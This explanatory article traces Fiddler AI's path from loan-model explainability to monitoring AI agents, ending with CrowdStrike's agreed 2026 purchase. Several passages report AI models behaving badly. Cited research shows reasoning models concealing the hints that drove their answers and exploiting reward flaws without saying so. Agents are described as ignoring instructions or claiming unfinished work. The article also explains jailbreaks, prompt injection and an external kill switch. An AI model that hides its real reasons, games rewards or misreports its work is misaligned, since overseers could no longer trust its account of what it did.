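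Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that important decisions called for models simple enough for people to read directly, rather than models that need separate explanations. Rudin wrote that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or income, although many developers assume that simpler models are less accurate. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, was just as accurate.

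Rudin also argued that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful to the model. If it were, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the rest, and users cannot be sure which those are. Shapley values have a related weakness, even though they add up exactly. In the loan example, the value of 0.225 for income does not show that income was worth 0.20 before the model counted debt and 0.25 after.

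This criticism was awkward for Fiddler because its first market was finance, and loan applications are mostly the kind of data on which Rudin expected simple models to do well. Gade wrote in 2019 that banks had good procedures for checking simple models and would need new tools as they moved to complex ones, but he did not show that they should move. Kenthapadi (2022), who had joined Fiddler as chief scientist, came closer to addressing the question in slides from May 2022. He presented simple models as one of two legitimate approaches, alongside explaining complex ones, but he also listed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin calls a myth when people treat it as a general rule.

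Rudin's argument is strongest for lending and criminal justice. It is weaker for images, where she accepts that neural networks have made models much more accurate, though she thinks developers can make even those models easier to interpret. Her argument does not weaken the case for monitoring, since simple models can drift too.

Another objection is that explanations can be manipulated deliberately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model could decide on race alone while two of the most popular attribution methods produced explanations that looked harmless. This matters less to a company honestly looking for faults in its own model than to a regulator or customer who has to rely on explanations from a company with something to hide. Merrick and Taly's paper, published two months earlier, offered advice on comparison groups and margins of error to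 prevent honest mistakes, not fraud.

Gade acknowledged to Vanian in 2021 that it was often still hard to explain how AI systems reached their predictions, and he told Le that people's understanding of complex models was "still quite limited". Researchers were still looking for a defence against the deception in August 2025, when *SHLIME* used the results of Slack and colleagues as its reference point for attempts to make the two methods harder to fool.

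## Language models, agents and the agreed sale to CrowdStrike, 2023 to 2026

Fiddler built its first product for models that answer in a fixed form, such as a loan score or a prediction that a customer will leave. A lender can compare a loan score with what happens later and work out how much each of a few inputs contributed to it. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, writes free text. It might explain a repayment rule correctly in many different wordings and then give an equally plausible explanation that is wrong, and software that compares numbers can't distinguish the two.

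Feature attribution, which divides a model's numerical output among its inputs, also carried over badly. Software can divide the probability of each word a language model writes among the words before it, but a 500-word prompt and a 200-word answer would produce about 100,000 shares, few of which would help someone who only wants to know whether the answer is true. Drift monitoring carried over better because Fiddler already sorted text into clusters. If customers suddenly began asking a shop's chatbot about a product recall, the shop would know that the questions had changed, but not whether the chatbot was answering them well.

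AI agents made the problem harder because they carry out tasks in several steps and often call other software. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a 20-step task correctly only about 67 per cent of the time, and the final result may not show which step failed. Otto (2026) notes in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* that an agent can hold valid credentials and use approved tools yet still make bad decisions, ignore instructions or claim to have done work it never finished.

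### Scoring text with other models

Fiddler used small models to check the text going into and coming out of large ones. A small model scores each message for each kind of risk, and the guardrail flags or blocks the message if a score passes a limit. This works better than a list of banned words, which anyone can get around by rephrasing. Using a large model for every check would be slower and could cost as much as generating the answer.

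Fiddler's guardrails check for toxic language, personal or health information that should stay private, and two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get the model to break its own rules. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them. Prompt injection is more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can act on the planted instructions.

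Fiddler says its scoring models, called Centor, add less than 80 milliseconds to each request they review (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). A person talking to a chatbot would hardly notice that delay, but it could add up for an agent. If an agent calls a model 100 times in a row, and a guardrail takes 80 milliseconds to check each input and another 80 to check each output, the checks add 16 seconds.

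A guardrail's speed also matters less than its accuracy. If a company handles a million messages a day, 1,000 of them attacks, a guardrail that catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless messages would stop 950 attacks and miss 50. It would also block 9,990 harmless messages, so fewer than one in ten blocked messages would be an attack. The company could raise the threshold for blocking to annoy fewer customers, but the guardrail would then miss more attacks. A buyer therefore needs both error rates, preferably measured by someone other than the seller on messages like the buyer's own. No outside test of Centor's speed or accuracy has turned up.

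### One request that goes wrong

A guardrail checks one piece of text at a time, so it can miss a fault that arises between steps. To help find such faults, Fiddler records an agent's work at several levels. The broadest is the application, such as a company's travel assistant. It contains sessions, each covering one user's conversation, and the agents that took part. A trace covers a single request from start to finish, and each operation within it is a span.

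On 16 November 2026 the chip maker AMD announced that it would pair its AI hardware with Fiddler's software. In EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026), AMD says that one request to a company's agent can involve hundreds of operations, and that the usual server checks can look normal while the agent uses the wrong document. AMD named no customer and gave no performance results, costs or launch date.

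Such a fault can escape notice. In an invented example, an employee asks a travel agent program to book a nine-hour flight. The company's 2024 policy allowed business class on flights over eight hours, but the 2026 policy requires a manager's approval. Both documents are still in the company's files.

| Span | State of the servers | Contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Normal | A nine-hour flight next Tuesday |
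| Search for the travel policy | Normal | The 2024 policy |
| Ask a model which class is allowed | Normal | Business class, no approval needed |
| Book the ticket | Normal | A business-class seat |

Every server replied quickly and without an error. A guardrail would have blocked nothing, because nobody attacked the agent or wrote anything offensive. The model's answer could have passed even a check for made-up answers, because it agreed with the document the model had been given. The mistake is visible only in the second span, and a person or a program could catch it there only with the information that the 2024 policy is out of date.

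Once an engineer has found the bad span, they can search the records for every other trace in which an agent read the 2024 policy, find out how many bookings it affected, and remove the document. Without the records, the company might have blamed the model, replaced it with a more expensive one and gone on booking the wrong seats.

Fiddler's software can also test an agent before a company deploys it. Deutscher reports that it can try different combinations of models and settings to find the least risky one, and that it looks for problems such as malicious AI-written code and training data leaks. In the travel example, such a test would have caught the fault only if it had included a question on which the two policies differed.

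### Knowing why an agent acted

In his statement on the sale to CrowdStrike, which Deutscher quotes, Gade said that companies have to follow what their agents do, step in when one strays and be able to explain why an agent acted as it did. CrowdStrike (2026) promised customers similar abilities when it announced the purchase, and said they would also be able to prove that an agent had stayed within its task.

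An agent's actions are easier to establish than its reasons. The search, the document and the booking are events in ordinary software, which can log them reliably as long as engineers have connected every tool the agent uses. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they produce this text in the same way as any other, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

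*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured how often this happens. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or data in the prompt that gave the answer away. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so honest reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

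The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could score highly by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task properly. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

The two models in the study date from early 2025 and are well behind current ones. The questions were also easy enough that a model could use a hint without writing about it, whereas a model on a long task may have to work through its plan in writing. So the percentages don't carry over directly to a travel agent program in 2026, but they do show that a plausible written reason, even a long and detailed one, is not proof of the cause.

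Engineers can test for the cause by changing one thing and rerunning the request, much as Fiddler's first product let users change a loan applicant's income. Suppose an engineer gives the travel agent the 2024 policy 20 times and it books business class 19 times, then gives it the 2026 policy 20 times and it asks for approval 18 times. That is good evidence that the document caused the booking, whatever the model wrote about its reasons. Repetition is necessary because a language model can respond differently to the same request. Fiddler's records help because an engineer needs to know exactly what the agent received at each step to repeat the run.

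Gade is right that companies should want to know why an agent acted. Investigators can start with a log that includes the model's stated reasoning. A bank that has to defend a decision to a regulator would also need the reruns.

### Funding and the agreement with CrowdStrike

Fiddler extended its Series B in late 2024, and on 27 January 2026 it announced a $30 million Series C led by RPS Ventures. Fiddler says it has raised $100 million in total, while databases of private companies list between $91 million and $93 million. The seed round and Series A, B and C add up to $75.2 million, which leaves about $16 million to $18 million for the extension based on the databases' totals, or almost $25 million based on Fiddler's. Fiddler may have rounded its total up, or counted smaller investments that the databases missed.

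Nine months after the Series C, on 3 November, CrowdStrike announced at its conference in Barcelona that it had agreed to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, which runs simulated attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses. CrowdStrike did not disclose either price, but Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report that put Fiddler's at $400 million and Dreadnode's at $95 million. If the report is right, the price for Fiddler is about four times what the company had raised, though this does not show how much Gade or any investor will receive. CrowdStrike expects to pay mostly in cash and the rest in its own shares, which recipients will get in stages as they meet certain conditions. Buyers often use such terms to persuade founders and engineers to stay.

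CrowdStrike plans to sell the software as Falcon Observe, part of its Falcon security platform. George Kurtz, its chief executive, called it a flight recorder for agents. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) quotes him telling the audience that a company can't shrug and tell a regulator or its board "The model did it". Gade has made the same complaint about engineers who shrugged when asked what a model had done.

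Traces help people investigate after an agent has failed, and CrowdStrike has a separate product for stopping an agent while it is running. Its new AI Kill Switch lets an administrator shut an agent down, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting. Kurtz stressed that the switch sits outside the model, where the agent can't override or rewrite it. An administrator has to decide when to use it, which gives the company control but takes time. The travel agent program, for example, would have booked the seat long before anyone looked at the trace.

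CrowdStrike expects the purchase to close in the last quarter of its financial year, which ends on 31 January 2027. EconoTimes still described it as a proposed acquisition on 17 November, and no later announcement of its completion has been found. Gade remains Fiddler's chief executive until the sale closes. CrowdStrike has said that Dreadnode's team will join its Cyber Superintelligence Lab, but Gade's post has not been announced. He may join a much larger organisation than the one that made the offer, because CrowdStrike agreed on 23 November to buy Zscaler, a network security company with about 8,000 customers.

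### A neutral layer with an owner

Gade has also argued that companies need a neutral layer of software to oversee their agents, and Fiddler presents its control plane as that layer. Neutrality here is partly about compatibility, since a large company may use models from several suppliers and build its agents with different tools, and would rather not have a separate monitoring system for each. Otto reports that Fiddler works with LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock and Google ADK, three common systems for building agents. CrowdStrike has good commercial reasons to preserve this compatibility, since its customers will keep using agents from many suppliers.

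Neutrality can also mean that the overseer has no stake in what it finds, and the sale affects this kind of neutrality because CrowdStrike sells AI of its own. In September 2026 it introduced SafeMind, a set of AI models for security work, and in November it added a service in which a SafeMind model attacks a customer's systems to find weaknesses. If a customer uses Falcon Observe to monitor CrowdStrike's own agents, CrowdStrike will supply both the agents and the evidence of how they behaved. Fiddler already had a tie of this kind, since Amazon sells Bedrock and its Alexa Fund invested in Fiddler in 2021, but a minority investor has much less say over a product than an owner.

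The records raise another concern, because a detailed trace of an agent's work may contain customer data and business plans. Alspach reports that Kurtz said the results of Dreadnode's tests would make SafeMind's model stronger, and that CrowdStrike expects both acquisitions to benefit SafeMind. CrowdStrike has not explained how Fiddler will help, or whether this will involve customers' traces. Fiddler's software can run on a customer's own systems, which should make it easier to keep the traces there. A cautious customer would still want the contract to forbid training on the traces, and would want to be able to give them to an outside auditor in a form that doesn't depend on CrowdStrike's software.

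Gade does not appear to have answered this objection. He came closest when he said, in his statement on the sale, that AI security and observability are converging. That is a reason for a customer to buy both from one company, but it doesn't explain how the company would judge its own agents.

His recent comments concern faults that businesses already encounter. In 2021 he said that AI regulation would and should become more common. No later statement by him on a particular AI law has turned up, nor has any statement on whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Kurtz told the Barcelona audience that slowing down AI development "won't fix the risks in front of us", because attackers already have powerful models. It is not known whether Gade agrees.
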